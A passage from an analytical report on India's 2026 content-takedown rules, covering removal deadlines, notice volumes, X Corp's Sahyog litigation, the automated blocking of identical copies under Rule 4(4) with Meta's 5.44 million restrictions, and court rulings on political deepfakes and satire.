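| Notice arrives | Sunday 01:10 | Sunday 01:10 |
| Night moderator opens it | Sunday 01:30 | Sunday 01:30 |
| Marathi speaker watches the clip | Sunday 09:00 | Before 04:10, if one is on duty |
| Irrigation department confirms or denies the announcement | Monday 10:00 | After the deadline |
| Lawyer checks the legal ground | Monday 11:30 | After the deadline |
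| Platform must have removed the clip | Monday 13:10 | Sunday 04:10 |

If the clip is fake, the old timetable is far too slow, because people would have fled their homes or learned to ignore the next warning long before Monday lunchtime. If the clip is genuine and the police are wrong, perhaps because the department is embarrassed about a decision it has reversed, the new timetable means a true warning is taken down on the night when people most need it. At 04:10 the platform can't tell whether the clip is genuine and can only judge whether the notice looks valid.

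Now suppose the message that arrives at 01:10 on Sunday is a woman's complaint about a fake nude. The old rule gave the platform 24 hours to act, and the new one gives it two. The moderator has to decide whether the picture shows nudity and whether the complainant is the person in it or acts for her. Most trained staff could do that within two hours without a lawyer, and removing a picture by mistake would rarely deprive the public of anything.

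### How many notices agencies send

Agencies sent social media platforms about 298,000 links between March and July, according to official figures released in August 2026. State authorities sent about 244,000 of them, or 82 per cent. I4C flagged about 51,000, many of them connected with cyber fraud, critical infrastructure and stock-investment scams (Ranjan, *Cybercrime crackdown*, 2026). If the I4C links are part of the total, as they seem to be, all other central agencies together sent about 3,000.

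Other reports for the same months refer to nearly 200,000 "blocking orders", a figure from The Indian Express, which counted about 195,000 orders: nearly 100,000 to Instagram, around 80,000 to Facebook and nearly 15,000 to YouTube. The two totals count different things.

| Figure | Unit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| About 298,000 | Links | Social media platforms generally, March to July 2026 |
| About 195,000 | Orders | Instagram, Facebook and YouTube, March to July 2026 |
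| 2,312 | Orders through Sahyog | 19 platforms, October 2024 to October 2025 |
| 111,185 | Pieces of content | All notices under section 79(3)(b), up to March 2025 |

The first two figures are easiest to reconcile if most of the "orders" were single links. Dureja says an order can cover hundreds of posts, but 298,000 links spread over 195,000 orders would average at most about 1.5 links each, even if every link went to those three services. If most orders were single links, the other 100,000 or so links would have gone to X, messaging apps and other platforms. No official breakdown confirms this, and the newspaper's figure may include some blocking orders under section 69A, although the newspaper describes those as separate.

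Headlines attributing all 195,000 orders to the Union government also seem to be wrong. Central agencies sent only about 54,000 links in total, so most of the orders must have come from the states. This matters for accountability because each state's own officials conduct the monthly review of its notices, and MeitY can't vouch for those notices.

Orders rose from 2,312 in about a year to 195,000 in five months, an 84-fold increase in number and a larger one in monthly rate. Part of the rise is probably due to a change in what counts as an order. The Home Ministry recorded 111,185 blocked items up to March 2025, so the earlier orders must often have listed many items each, unless most notices bypassed the portal. Even so, 298,000 links in five months is a large increase on anything recorded before.

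The government defends the volume as a small share of what Indians post. By its estimate, Meta's roughly 600 million users in India produce 78,703 pieces of content every 68 seconds, and it is "reasonable to expect" that one of them may be unlawful (quoted in Business Today, *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts*, 2026). It added that the state could not "allow free rein to lawlessness in cyberspace". The estimate makes the total plausible, since any country with that many users will have a great deal of fraud and abuse, but it is not evidence that agencies picked the right posts.

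The evidence on that question is thin and mixed. The government says most of what I4C flagged over two years concerned cross-border financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. But I4C accounts for only about a sixth of the links, and no comparable account exists for the states' 82 per cent. The government also does not appear to have published how many notices concerned deepfakes. Dureja reports that users shared examples of blocked Instagram posts that supported student protests or criticised the government's policy on ethanol in fuel, alongside some deepfakes. A senior official told The Indian Express that a "considerable share" of the orders went out as the protests gathered momentum, according to The Wire's *Between March and July, Govt Issued a Blocking Order Every 68 Seconds*. Police would also have had more incitement and rumour to deal with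 then, so the timing alone doesn't prove censorship. A published sample of notices, with their legal grounds and the posts concerned, would be more useful for settling the question than totals.

### X Corp's case against the notice route

X Corp, which runs the social network X, went to the Karnataka High Court in March 2025. It argues that section 79(3)(b) gives officials no power to order removals. It says the provision only describes when a platform loses an immunity, and that Parliament put the power to block in section 69A. If any authorised officer can get the same result with a notice, officials can bypass the safeguards that led the Supreme Court to uphold section 69A in *Shreya Singhal*.

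The government replies that section 79(3)(b) expressly mentions notification by "the appropriate Government or its agency", so some official must be able to issue notices. In its view, a notice isn't a blocking order, because a platform that ignores a notice risks losing its immunity but commits no crime.

Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed X's petition on 24 September 2025. He held that the constitutional right to free expression in Article 19 belongs to citizens, so a foreign company could not invoke it. He also held that *Shreya Singhal* concerned the 2011 rules, which the 2021 rules have replaced, and that courts must interpret the new rules on their own terms. He said that American free-speech doctrine had no place in the analysis, that social media could not remain in "anarchic freedom", and that regulation was necessary above all to protect women's dignity. He found that section 79(3)(b)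 and Rule 3(1)(d) provide a legal basis for Sahyog, which he called an instrument of public good. He also criticised X for obeying removal law in the United States while resisting similar demands in India.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that new rules displace *Shreya Singhal*. The Supreme Court interpreted section 79(3)(b) itself as well as the earlier rules, and Parliament has not changed that section since. But the 2015 judgment only partly helps X, because it left the government's power to send notices in place. X's better argument rests on the structure of the statute. If a notice has the practical effect of a blocking order, it is hard to see why Parliament would have put safeguards in section 69A.

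The Article 19 point, even if correct, settles little. X can still argue that Rule 3(1)(d) exceeds the IT Act, because that argument doesn't depend on the claimant's nationality. Indian users and publishers can also raise free expression themselves. Kunal Kamra and the senior advocate Haresh Jagtiani have done so in Bombay, as has DigiPub News India Foundation, which represents digital news publishers, in Karnataka.

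X and DigiPub both appealed to a two-judge bench of the Karnataka High Court. The Supreme Court's stay of 22 July 2026 halted both appeals along with the Bombay petitions, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The delay favours the government for now because the 2025 judgment stands while the appeals are paused. The system has also changed since the judge approved it. Notices now need a more senior signature and fuller reasons, which weakens X's complaint about arbitrary officials. But platforms have a twelfth of the time to examine them, which strengthens X's complaint that a notice is effectively an order.

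### The Gujarat deepfake case

Of these cases, only the one in Gujarat began with deepfakes. Vikas Vijay Nair filed a public interest petition, a suit that anyone may bring on the public's behalf, asking the High Court for a regulatory framework against AI-generated videos and photographs, particularly those that target constitutional and statutory authorities. In April 2026 the court told Meta, Google, X, Reddit and the document-sharing site Scribd to respond, and directed X to join Sahyog. LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reports that X asked the court on 14 August to modify that direction.

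X was thus under pressure to connect to a portal whose legality it was contesting in another state. Roy reports in *Supreme Court stays Gujarat HC case on AI deepfakes* that by 12 September the Supreme Court had stayed the Gujarat proceedings as well, at the government's request, and asked for responses by 5 October. A stay on further proceedings doesn't obviously suspend an order the High Court has already made, so it is unclear whether X still has to connect to the portal in the meantime.

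The petition emphasises ministers, judges and election commissioners. They do attract deepfakes, and a forged court order or election notice can do serious damage. But they are the people best able to answer a fake publicly and to reach an officer with the power to send a notice. A framework designed around them would do less for private victims, who need the two-hour complaint route to work.

### Speed and the time to check

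A sexual deepfake can reach a victim's family and employer in an evening, and a fake bank video can empty accounts overnight, so the previous 36-hour deadline was far too long for both. The argument against a three-hour deadline is that it leaves too little time to check whether a notice is right. According to Newslaundry's *Takedown orders surge on Meta amid crackdown on posts mocking Modi* (2026), the notices are not technically binding, but companies comply because they can't check their legality in time. A Meta employee told The News Minute, in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, that the posts Meta restricted in India had been the subject of notices and did not break its own rules. Without the notices, Meta would presumably have left them up.

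Staffing is a poor excuse for the largest companies. The government's figure of 78,703 posts every 68 seconds refers to user uploads, not posts that agencies flag. According to the Indian Express figures, Instagram and Facebook together received about 1,200 orders a day. If each concerned one post and took 15 minutes to review, that would be around 300 hours of work a day, or 37 eight-hour shifts. Meta would need more people than this average suggests, because notices arrive in bursts and in many languages, but the cost would still be small for a company with 600 million users in the country.

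Hiring more night moderators won't speed up decisions that depend on someone outside the company. A reviewer can recognise a nude or a known scam in minutes, but deciding whether a minister really made a remark, or whether a report about a named businessman is defamatory, may take days. A uniform deadline therefore gives too much time for some content and too little for the rest. MeitY could have limited the two- or three-hour deadline to sexual images, fraud and immediate danger, and left defamation and criticism of officials at 36 hours or to a judge.

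A fast removal could also be provisional. Rule 3(1)(d) lets a platform disable access without deleting the file, so a company could block a post in India within three hours, have a lawyer review it the next day, and restore it if the notice proved baseless. Companies currently have little to gain by restoring posts. Requiring them to tell the user and complete a human review within, say, 36 hours would change that while keeping the speed that victims need. The December 2026 advisory asks platforms to pass notices on to users but doesn't require it.

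The three-hour limit binds every intermediary, including small ones such as a Malayalam film forum whose two moderators are asleep when a notice arrives. Such a site would have to pay for night cover it can't afford, use software to comply with every notice automatically, or miss the deadline and risk being sued.

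## Automated blocking of identical copies

A removal notice identifies a particular post, but a harmful clip is seldom posted only once. The people behind a deepfake of a well-known banker recommending a fraudulent fund may post it from hundreds of accounts, faster than an officer could report each link. Rule 4(4) of the IT Rules therefore directs large platforms to look for copies of content they have already removed.

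### From "endeavour" to "deploy"

The rule dates from 2021 and does not mention synthetic media. It covers depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and any material "exactly identical in content" to something the platform has removed under Rule 3(1)(d), the provision on court orders and government notices. It originally required large platforms only to "endeavour to deploy" automated tools or other technology to find this material. In February 2026 MeitY removed the word "endeavour", which Sinha describes as turning a request into a legal mandate. A platform without a working system now risks losing safe harbour, and can no longer answer that it tried or that the tools weren't good enough.

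The amended law keeps the older safeguards, at least on paper. It still requires "appropriate human oversight" and a periodic review of the tools for accuracy and bias, according to *What is Modi's automated takedown law*, a Reuters explainer by Vengattil and Kalra (2026). The 2021 rule also required platforms' measures to be proportionate, taking account of free speech and privacy, and the amendment appears to have left that condition unchanged.

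These safeguards are weak in practice because they apply to the tool rather than to each decision. A platform could comply by testing a sample of matches every few months, without anyone reviewing a given post before the tool blocks it. The rule sets no acceptable error rate and does not require platforms to publish their reviews. A platform that neglects oversight may lose its protection from liability for what users post, but this penalty does not help a user whose lawful post it has blocked.

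Rule 4(4) is also hard to reconcile with the November 2025 reforms, which require a senior officer to sign each notice, give reasons and specify the exact location of the material. Copies need no such notice, and software applies the officer's decision about one post to others the officer has never seen. Suppose a fact-checker publishes a reel that plays the banker clip under a large red "FAKE". The reel contains the same footage, but it is meant to expose the fraud and breaks no law.

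Whether Rule 4(4) covers the fact-checker's reel depends on what must be identical. If the whole post must match, including the caption and everything else on screen, the rule doesn't apply to the reel. If a single matching photo or clip is enough, the platform has to block the reel. The first reading fits the word "exactly" better and does less damage to speech, but it would let a fraudster avoid the block by adding a new caption.

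The rule offers limited help to victims of sexual deepfakes. If a woman complains to a platform about a fake nude, the platform removes it under Rule 3(2)(b), but that removal does not trigger the automated search for identical copies. The search is triggered only if a court or the police also send an order or notice, or if the image falls within the rule's separate category of rape and child abuse. MeitY separately asks large platforms to look for re-uploads in its procedure on intimate images, but the procedure lacks the force of a rule.

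### What Rule 2(1B) protects

Rule 2(1B), which MeitY added in February 2026, provides that removing content in compliance with the IT Rules does not by itself breach section 79(2)(a) or (b). Argus Partners' *Overview Of The IT Intermediary Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) explains that the rule covers removals by reasonable technical measures, including automated tools, and applies to all information, synthetic or not.

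Rule 2(1B) protects only removals that comply with the rules, and blocking a post that merely resembles a banned one arguably doesn't comply. The rule also doesn't give a platform immunity from a user who sues over a wrongful block. But few users will sue over a single post, so platforms still have an incentive to delete when in doubt.

### How software recognises a copy

The strictest method is exact hashing. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of digits, its fingerprint. Identical files always have the same fingerprint, and false matches between different files are practically nonexistent. Changing a single pixel produces an unrelated fingerprint, so the method is easy to defeat. Messaging apps compress videos, so a clip that someone saves from a chat and posts on Instagram no longer matches the original's fingerprint.

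Perceptual hashing instead records roughly what a picture looks like. PDQ, an algorithm Facebook released in 2019, shrinks an image, keeps the broad pattern of light and dark, and stores it as 256 bits. To compare two images, software counts the bits that differ. Unrelated images differ in about 128 bits, as two random strings would, and Facebook suggested treating a difference of 31 or fewer as a match. A higher threshold catches more edited copies but also more lookalikes, such as two party posters that use the same template but different names.

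A third technique looks for parts that files share by comparing fingerprints taken from successive moments of a video or soundtrack, or from regions of a picture. Copyright systems such as YouTube's Content ID work this way, so a film studio can find two minutes of its film inside a longer upload.

For the banker clip, the three methods would give roughly these results:

| New upload | Exact hash | Perceptual hash | Shared-part matching |
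|---|---|---|---|
| The original file again | Match | Match | Match |
| The clip after a messaging app compressed it | No match | Match | Match |
| The clip with a line of text added | No match | Usually a match | Match |
| A fact-checker's reel with five seconds of the clip | No match | Rarely a match | Match |
| A different video of the same banker | No match | No match | No match |

Blocking the last of these would take face recognition or a keyword filter, which goes beyond any reading of "exactly identical". Exact hashing is the safest method for speech, but it would make Rule 4(4) almost useless against anyone trying to evade the rule. Meta says it detects "100% identical copies", which sounds like exact hashing but could also mean a complete match of a photo inside a different post. Meta does not appear to have published which method it uses.

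Once a platform has restricted a post, it can store the post's fingerprint and compare every new upload with it. It can also search existing posts for matches. The collection of fingerprints grows with each notice, and Rule 4(4) sets no expiry date for them. It also doesn't require a platform to delete a fingerprint if a court later sets the notice aside.

The government estimates that Indian users of Meta's services post about 100 million items a day. If the software wrongly matched one upload in 100,000, it would block 1,000 lawful posts a day.

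### Meta's 5.44 million restrictions

Meta restricted access to 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Hindustan Times' *Meta's India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026) reported that India's total was the second-highest in the world, after Indonesia's 20.6 million. The two countries accounted for about 96 per cent of the 27.1 million items that Meta restricted under local laws.

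The mandate applied for only 131 days of that half-year. If Meta restricted content at its old rate until 20 February, it must have restricted about 41,000 items a day afterwards, roughly its total for the previous half-year.

Meta attributes the jump to automated detection of identical copies under Indian law, not to more legal requests. The scale supports the first part of that explanation. Facebook and Instagram received about 180,000 orders between March and July, according to Indian Express figures, so removing one post per order would have produced a total far below 5 million. But notices were also rising steeply, and each new notice gives the software more to match.

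Dividing 5.44 million by 180,000 gives a rough average of 30 items per order, though the two figures cover slightly different periods. The spread is probably very uneven, since most posts have few copies and a viral clip may have thousands. If 1 per cent of the orders accounted for all the copies, each of those 1,800 orders would have led to about 2,900 further restrictions.

Meta's total does not separate synthetic items from other items, originals from copies, or mistaken blocks from correct ones. It counts Facebook and Instagram posts together with whole accounts, so an account with ten years of posts may count the same as a single reel. It also excludes content that Meta removes for breaking its own rules.

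Vengattil and Kalra report that Google received requests covering more than 65,000 pieces of content in India over the same six months, its highest ever. This figure is hard to compare with Meta's because it counts what officials asked for, while Meta's counts what the company blocked. Google also gives no details of any automated matching, and X has not published recent figures on Indian requests.

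In April 2026, two months after the mandate took effect, Meta sounded much less confident about automated detection. A lawyer had asked the Delhi High Court (2026) to stop people from circulating an unauthorised recording of a 13 April hearing. Meta's counsel, Arvind Datar, told the judges that, as far as he knew, it was not technically feasible for the company to proactively identify posts containing the recording. Google also said it could not keep such recordings off its platform. Its lawyers and the petitioner disagreed about whether two YouTube links showed the hearing, and the court ordered Google to remove both.

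Meta's two positions can be reconciled, because finding further copies of one known file is much easier than finding every recording of an event, which different people may have filmed, cropped or edited. But the judges might fairly ask how Meta restricted millions of items in the same half-year that it called proactive searching infeasible.

### The LiveLaw and Youth Congress petitions

Challenges to Rule 4(4) by LiveLaw and the Youth Congress are now before the Delhi High Court. LiveLaw wants two reels about Supreme Court proceedings restored after Instagram restricted them in late October. The court issued notice on 19 November (LiveLaw, 2026), which means only that it asked the other parties to respond and had not yet taken a view.

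It is unclear how reporting on a court case came to match banned content. News outlets often use the same footage of a hearing, so a notice against one outlet's misleading edit could get another's accurate report blocked if the software matched the shared footage. Alternatively, an agency may have sent a notice against LiveLaw's reels themselves.

Manu Jain, who runs social media for the Indian Youth Congress, filed the other petition on 25 November against MeitY, the Home Ministry and Meta. It concerns posts by party members that Meta blocked in India between 29 September and 23 November. They include birthday wishes between party workers, a tribute to a former prime minister, and a wedding invitation handed to Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition in the Lok Sabha. The Pioneer's *Congress moves Delhi High Court against Meta* also mentions a post about a party official's 3,000-kilometre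 march. Jain says the posts share only Gandhi's name or photograph, and argues that Meta's system treats these as keywords.

Some details suggest a fault. Jha reports in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court* that Meta blocked a post about Gandhi's lecture at the University of Chicago and restored it the same day. Meta blocked other posts months after publication, which could mean it was searching old posts for a newly banned image, although a late government notice would have the same effect.

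A keyword filter could explain the pattern, but ordinary matching could produce much of it too. Indian party workers often decorate birthday greetings with a standard portrait of their leader. If an agency had a post with that portrait removed, software that matched shared parts would then block every greeting that used it. That would not explain the blocking of a new photograph of a couple handing Gandhi their wedding card, unless the photograph had already appeared in a post that an agency had reported. Either way, Meta would be blocking posts that are clearly not exactly identical. Jain doesn't have the company's records, which would show what each post matched.

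Meta opposed the petition on 3 December. *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC* (Biswas, 2026) reports that the company told the court that the Youth Congress should have used the complaint procedure in the IT Rules before suing, and that the dispute over the rule was between the petitioner and the central government. The judges postponed the case to 18 January 2027 because the lawyer due to argue it for Jain was unavailable.

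Meta's point about complaints has some merit for individual posts, since a grievance officer could compare the blocked post with the banned one and restore it. But it doesn't answer objections to the rule itself, which a grievance officer cannot strike down. Complaining is also hard when users don't know what the software matched. Each notice that party members received mentioned only an automated system "implemented pursuant to legal requirements", and Jain says none cited an order.

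Meta has a stronger procedural argument. In October 2026 Justice Amit Mahajan of the same court held that a user could not seek the return of an Instagram account from Meta by writ petition, the procedure normally used against public authorities. Jha's *Instagram account block by Meta has to be challenged* reports Mahajan's reasoning that Instagram helps shape public opinion but does not perform a public function, so the user must bring an ordinary civil suit. Jain and LiveLaw could reply that a platform enforcing Rule 4(4) is carrying out the state's instructions rather than its own policy. If that fails, they can still challenge the rule itself in a case against the government.

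The government does not appear to have answered either petition in court yet. However, Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026) reports that in August MeitY told Meta's executives not to let AI take down posts without human review. An official said that Meta's software had removed a government department's post about the extradition of supporters of Khalistan, a proposed Sikh state, because it contained the word "pro-Khalistan". Meta had also taken down a post by the Prime Minister.

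Those errors came from Meta's own moderation, not Rule 4(4), but the same reasoning applies to matching, which considers context no more than a keyword filter does. Officials also asked Meta that month for human review of suspected deepfakes and for safeguards against repeat uploads, according to Free Press Journal's *India Urges Meta To Align Content Policies With Indian Laws*. A platform can do both, but human review would be expensive at 41,000 restrictions a day. At one minute each, it would take 85 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

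### Other blocked posts

Journalists and rights groups have collected many more cases, though the cause is often uncertain. Instagram restricted the account of the political cartoonist Satish Acharya from September to October. In mid-November SFLC.in found that Meta was withholding posts about a memoir by Sonia Gandhi, a former Congress president. Iyer (2026) reports in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* that Instagram restricted a reel in India on 11 October, the day after the Delhi protest. The reel, which showed a woman clinging to a pole as police tried to detain her, had more than 11 million views by then.

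Raghav Trivedi, an independent journalist with 772,000 followers, told Mehrotra for *Shrinking reach, silent bans* (2026) that Instagram blocked eight of his videos in 48 hours, each within about 35 minutes of upload. That speed suggests that software blocked them. But Meta has connected its systems to Sahyog, the government's notice portal, so an agency watching his account could have had each video blocked almost as quickly. If that happened, a person decided to censor him, and repealing Rule 4(4) would not have prevented the blocking.

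Iyer writes that Meta now seems to restrict content proactively, without explicit government orders. That is accurate for the individual post, but if the system works as the rule requires, each match traces back to an order or notice against another post. Users can't check this, because Meta rarely explains its restrictions. The duty in the IT Rules to notify users and hear their objections probably doesn't help, because it applies when a platform acts on its own initiative, and a platform that blocks a match does not. MeitY's December 2026 advisory on telling users about takedown notices may not help either, because a match has no notice of its own for the platform to pass on.

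### Is it mostly political speech?

Critics say the government presented the mandate as a response to deepfakes and is now using it mainly against political speech. The first claim is fair, since Argus Partners describes the February amendments as a response to the rapid increase in deepfakes and other AI-generated content. But Rule 4(4) applies equally to genuine footage, and none of the posts in the Youth Congress petition is reported to be synthetic.

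The evidence for "mainly" is much weaker. Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that SFLC.in analysed content that platforms took down after the youth protests earlier in the year and found that most of it was political. SFLC.in's tracker recorded restrictions on 268 posts and 83 accounts across Meta's platforms, X, Reddit and YouTube in the first 29 days of October. Instagram alone accounted for 174 of the posts, compared with 51 in July for Instagram, Facebook and X combined.

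The SFLC.in tracker lists cases that users reported or that the group found, so it is more likely to include a journalist's blocked video than 500 blocked copies of a fraudster's fake investment advertisement. It also includes posts that platforms blocked directly on official orders, so it doesn't isolate the effect of matching. Most of its cases date from after June, while the 5.44 million restrictions came before July.

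The Indian government says that most takedowns concern fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. This may well be true of automatically blocked copies too, because fraudsters post the same advertisement from many accounts, whereas most political posts have few duplicates. Meta's report that more than 20 million of its 20.6 million restrictions in Indonesia concerned gambling offers some support for this guess. But the Indian government's claim is about takedowns in general, and it has published nothing that would let outsiders check whether the claim holds for the copies.

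The number of lawful political posts restricted may matter more than their share of all restrictions. If 1 per cent of Meta's restrictions in the first half of 2026 had fallen on such posts, that would have been about 54,000 items, more than Meta restricted in India for any reason in the previous six months. Meta could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the kind of offence alleged in each original notice and the number of copies restricted as a result. It has already disclosed similar information for Indonesia, where it identified gambling as the main subject.

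## Court orders won by people shown in deepfakes

People shown in a deepfake can sue even if no officer is willing to send a removal notice. A court order gives a platform actual knowledge, as a notice does, and triggers the same three-hour deadline and, on large platforms, the same search for identical copies. A complaint through the two-hour route doesn't trigger that search, so a victim may want an order even after getting one copy removed.

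### Suing "Ashok Kumar"

The plaintiff rarely knows who made the video, so the suit names "Ashok Kumar", the Indian equivalent of John Doe. It also names the platforms, because they have to carry out the order. The cricketer Abhishek Sharma's suit in the Delhi High Court, *Abhishek Sharma vs Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026), has 19 defendants: Ashok Kumar, eight social media accounts, four traders, Amazon, Flipkart, Meta, X, MeitY and the telecommunications department.

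Most plaintiffs rely on personality rights, meaning control over the use of one's name, face and voice. No Indian statute creates these rights, so judges have derived them from the constitutional right to privacy and older rules against false endorsement. In 2024, the Bombay High Court used them to stop websites from offering AI versions of the singer Arijit Singh's voice. The right to privacy itself is better suited to cases about intimate images. Defamation law covers publications that damage a reputation, but truth is a defence, so judges are wary of restraining a publication before a trial has tested whether it is true.

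Trials take years, so the plaintiff applies at the outset for an interim injunction, which lasts until the judge changes it or decides the case. The judge asks whether the plaintiff has a prima facie case (one that looks sound at first sight), which side would suffer more from a wrong decision, and whether money could later compensate for the harm. Verma and Luthra (2026) note in *Regulation By Injunction* that AI reached Indian courts before the law had settled how to govern it.

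### The order for Shashi Tharoor

In March 2026, while the Congress MP Shashi Tharoor was campaigning in the Kerala election, videos spread in which a clone of his voice praised Pakistan's diplomacy as "absolute brilliance". The videos kept circulating after news organisations debunked them. Tharoor wrote to the government and the police on 2 April, and then sued.

Justice Mini Pushkarna of the Delhi High Court granted an interim order in *Shashi Tharoor versus Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026) on 8 May, 36 days after those letters and well after the campaign. The order directed X to block one link immediately. Meta's lawyer told the judge that the company had disabled the listed Instagram links that morning, and she ordered it to keep them offline. Tharoor had also complained about copies on WhatsApp, but the order lists no WhatsApp links.

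If Tharoor finds more fakes "similar" to these, he can send them to the platforms' lawyers. A platform that objects must tell him, and he can then go back to the judge. This process covers more than the identical copies covered by Rule 4(4) and saves him from filing a new suit for every upload, but the platform still makes the first decision.

X and Meta also had three weeks to give Tharoor the uploaders' identities, phone numbers, email addresses and login records. Disclosure lets a plaintiff pursue the uploaders and gives the uploaders a chance to defend themselves, since unidentified defendants can't be served with court papers. But it removes their anonymity before any court has heard from them.

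In 2025 the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of deepfakes of the cardiologist Naresh Trehan that promoted supposed cures. According to Mondaq, it gave the creators 24 hours and the platforms 36 hours from receiving the order. The platforms' deadline matched the limit in the IT Rules at the time. In another suit, over morphed videos and profane posts, the court told two platforms only to review the links under the IT Rules and their own policies.

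### Raghav Chadha and political satire

Raghav Chadha, a member of the upper house, left the Aam Aadmi Party for the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) in 2026 and became the target of many AI-made jokes. He sued over 52 items and, like Tharoor, complained that unknown people had cloned his voice, cadence and vocabulary. He asked for the items to be removed within 24 hours.

At a hearing on 21 May, Justice Subramonium Prasad saw no apparent violation of personality rights, because the posts criticised political decisions, Free Press Journal reported. Chadha's counsel then dropped that claim for the purposes of interim relief and argued only defamation, which made the case harder to win. SCC Online's *Public Figures Must Tolerate Political Satire, But Not Vulgar AI Deepfakes* explains that a judge should stop publication before trial only in exceptional cases, such as when the material is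 "malicious" or "palpably false". The Supreme Court applied this test in 2024, and it goes back to an English case of 1891. Justice Prasad added that a public figure must meet a higher standard than a private person.

On 1 July the judge refused to order the removal of 46 of the 52 items. He found that most of the material was satire about party-switching, alliances and policy, and that such decisions attract "both bouquets and brickbats" (quoted in Jha, *Politicians must be thick-skinned; satire about changing party not defamatory*). He ordered the platforms to remove the other six, which he called "profane and vulgar", and to disclose the subscriber details and internet addresses behind them. RawLaw's *Delhi High Court Orders Takedown of Six Vulgar AI Posts* adds that he barred the unknown posters from putting the same content on other platforms. Some reports mention five items because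 the judge said "five" in court, but the written order lists six, according to Bar and Bench's *Raghav Chadha personality rights*.

The judge gave the platforms two weeks to remove the posts, although the IT Rules allow only three hours after a court order. The order doesn't obviously suspend the rule, so a cautious company would act within three hours, though the platforms could argue that the judge's deadline takes priority.

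The result protects much political speech, but the line between the 46 items and the six is odd, because profanity doesn't determine whether a video contains a damaging lie. The judge seems to have relied on Chadha's dignity, which the Constitution protects, as much as on his reputation. Another Delhi judge reasoned similarly in a suit by the BJP spokesman Gaurav Bhatia. According to Asianet Newsable, Bhatia had to accept greater scrutiny as a public figure but not vulgar or sexually suggestive posts. Moderators can apply a vulgarity test fairly easily, but it doesn't address whether viewers will believe a deepfake is real.

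Justice Prasad said courts must weigh such content case by case until "stringent legislation" regulates it. The 2026 rules had been in force for four months by then, but a ministry, not Parliament, wrote them, and they don't specify when satire is defamatory.

### Saleem Iqbal Shervani and allegations of fact

In August 2026 another judge of the same court, Justice Tushar Rao Gedela, ordered Meta to take down two AI-generated videos about Saleem Iqbal Shervani, a former minister from the opposition Samajwadi Party. According to LiveLaw (2026), the videos claimed that he had used his "friend" Atiq Ahmed, an alleged gangster who has since died, to crush a strike at his factory, and had helped Ahmed gain power. The judge also barred two men whom Shervani had identified and sued, one who claimed to be a journalist and another who had republished the videos, from posting them again.

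The two cases are easy to reconcile on their facts. The satirists made fun of Chadha's actual change of party, while the Shervani videos made allegations that he denies and that viewers might believe. The harm came from the allegations and would have been much the same if a human presenter had made them without AI.

The order is also open to question because reporters often investigate politicians' links to criminals, and the 2024 test protects such reporting before trial unless the defence is bound to fail. LiveLaw reports that the judge made a prima facie finding and noted that the journalist's reply to a legal notice had not denied that the public could see the video, which is not an admission that the video is false.

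| | Tharoor | Chadha | Shervani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Personality rights | Defamation | Defamation |
| Material removed | One X link and the listed Instagram links | 6 of 52 items | 2 videos |
| Time allowed | X "forthwith"; Instagram links already disabled | 2 weeks | None reported |
| Later copies | Plaintiff sends similar posts to the platforms' lawyers | Posters barred from republishing | Plaintiff may return to Meta |
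| Uploaders' details | Within 3 weeks | Within 2 weeks, for the 6 items | No order reported |

Later orders have not clarified the limits of satire. In November 2026 the court ordered the removal of AI videos, images and posts about Delhi's chief minister, Rekha Gupta, and said satire must not inflict an "irreparable wound" on a person's dignity, according to webindia123's *Delhi HC orders removal of AI-generated videos targeting Rekha Gupta* (2026). Four months earlier, the court had been more tolerant of Chadha's critics.

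The outcome may depend as much on the legal claim as on the judge. A politician who relies on personality rights can avoid the strict test for defamation, because the court asks instead whether anyone used the politician's likeness without permission. Tharoor's order restrains unknown defendants from imitating him with AI for any "political" purpose, which on its face covers clearly labelled parody. Deccan Chronicle's *Delhi HC Orders Removal Of Fake, Obscene Content Targeting Kangana Ranaut* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the court barred the defendants in a suit by Ranaut, an actress and BJP MP, from using her speeches without authorisation. Removing obscene fakes of her is hard to object to, but critics need to be able to replay an MP's speeches. Justice Prasad's scepticism about personality rights in Chadha's case seems the better approach to political speech. False endorsements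 and fabricated statements like those attributed to Tharoor would still justify an order.

### Petitions asking the court to make the government act

Other litigants have asked the Delhi High Court for general regulation of deepfakes. The lawyer Chaitanya Rohilla petitioned in late 2023, after the Rashmika Mandanna clip, asking that the government identify and block deepfake websites and regulate AI (Oneindia, *Delhi HC Seeks Centre's Stand On PIL Against Deepfake*). In May 2024 Rajat Sharma, who runs the news channel India TV, asked the court to have deepfake apps blocked and a government officer appointed to handle the problem (Bar and Bench, *Journalist Rajat Sharma files PIL in Delhi High Court to block apps*). A model, Kanchan Nagar, brought a third petition, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *Govt Report to Delhi HC Stresses Deepfake Content Disclosure & Labeling*.

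MeitY set up a committee on deepfakes on 20 November 2024, the day before a hearing. Its members included officials, technical experts and a lawyer, but no victims or representatives of platforms. In *Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India* (2024), the Delhi High Court told the committee to hear from victims, platforms and websites that offer deepfakes, to study foreign laws such as the European Union's, and to report within three months if possible. When that period ended, the committee had met twice, and the court gave it another three months, according to The Week's *Deepfakes Delhi HC grants panel 3 months for comprehensive report* (2025).

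Judges used the committee as a reason to close other cases. In May 2025 the Delhi court told the broadcaster TV Today to send its suggestions to the committee (LiveLaw, *Delhi High Court Closes TV Today's Plea Against Misuse Of Deepfake*). That month the Supreme Court considered a lawyer's request for a court-monitored committee to draft a model law within 90 days, and sent him to the Delhi High Court (Vivek G., *Supreme Court Dismisses PIL on AI-Generated Deepfakes*). In December 2025 the Supreme Court closed another petition because MeitY had published draft rules (The Law Advice, *Supreme Court Closes PIL On AI Misuse*).

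The Delhi petitions do not appear to have produced a final ruling. They also seem to be outside the Supreme Court's stays, since Business Standard's *SC stays Gujarat HC proceedings on PIL seeking regulation of deepfakes* (2026) lists Karnataka and Bombay, but not Delhi, as the other courts involved.

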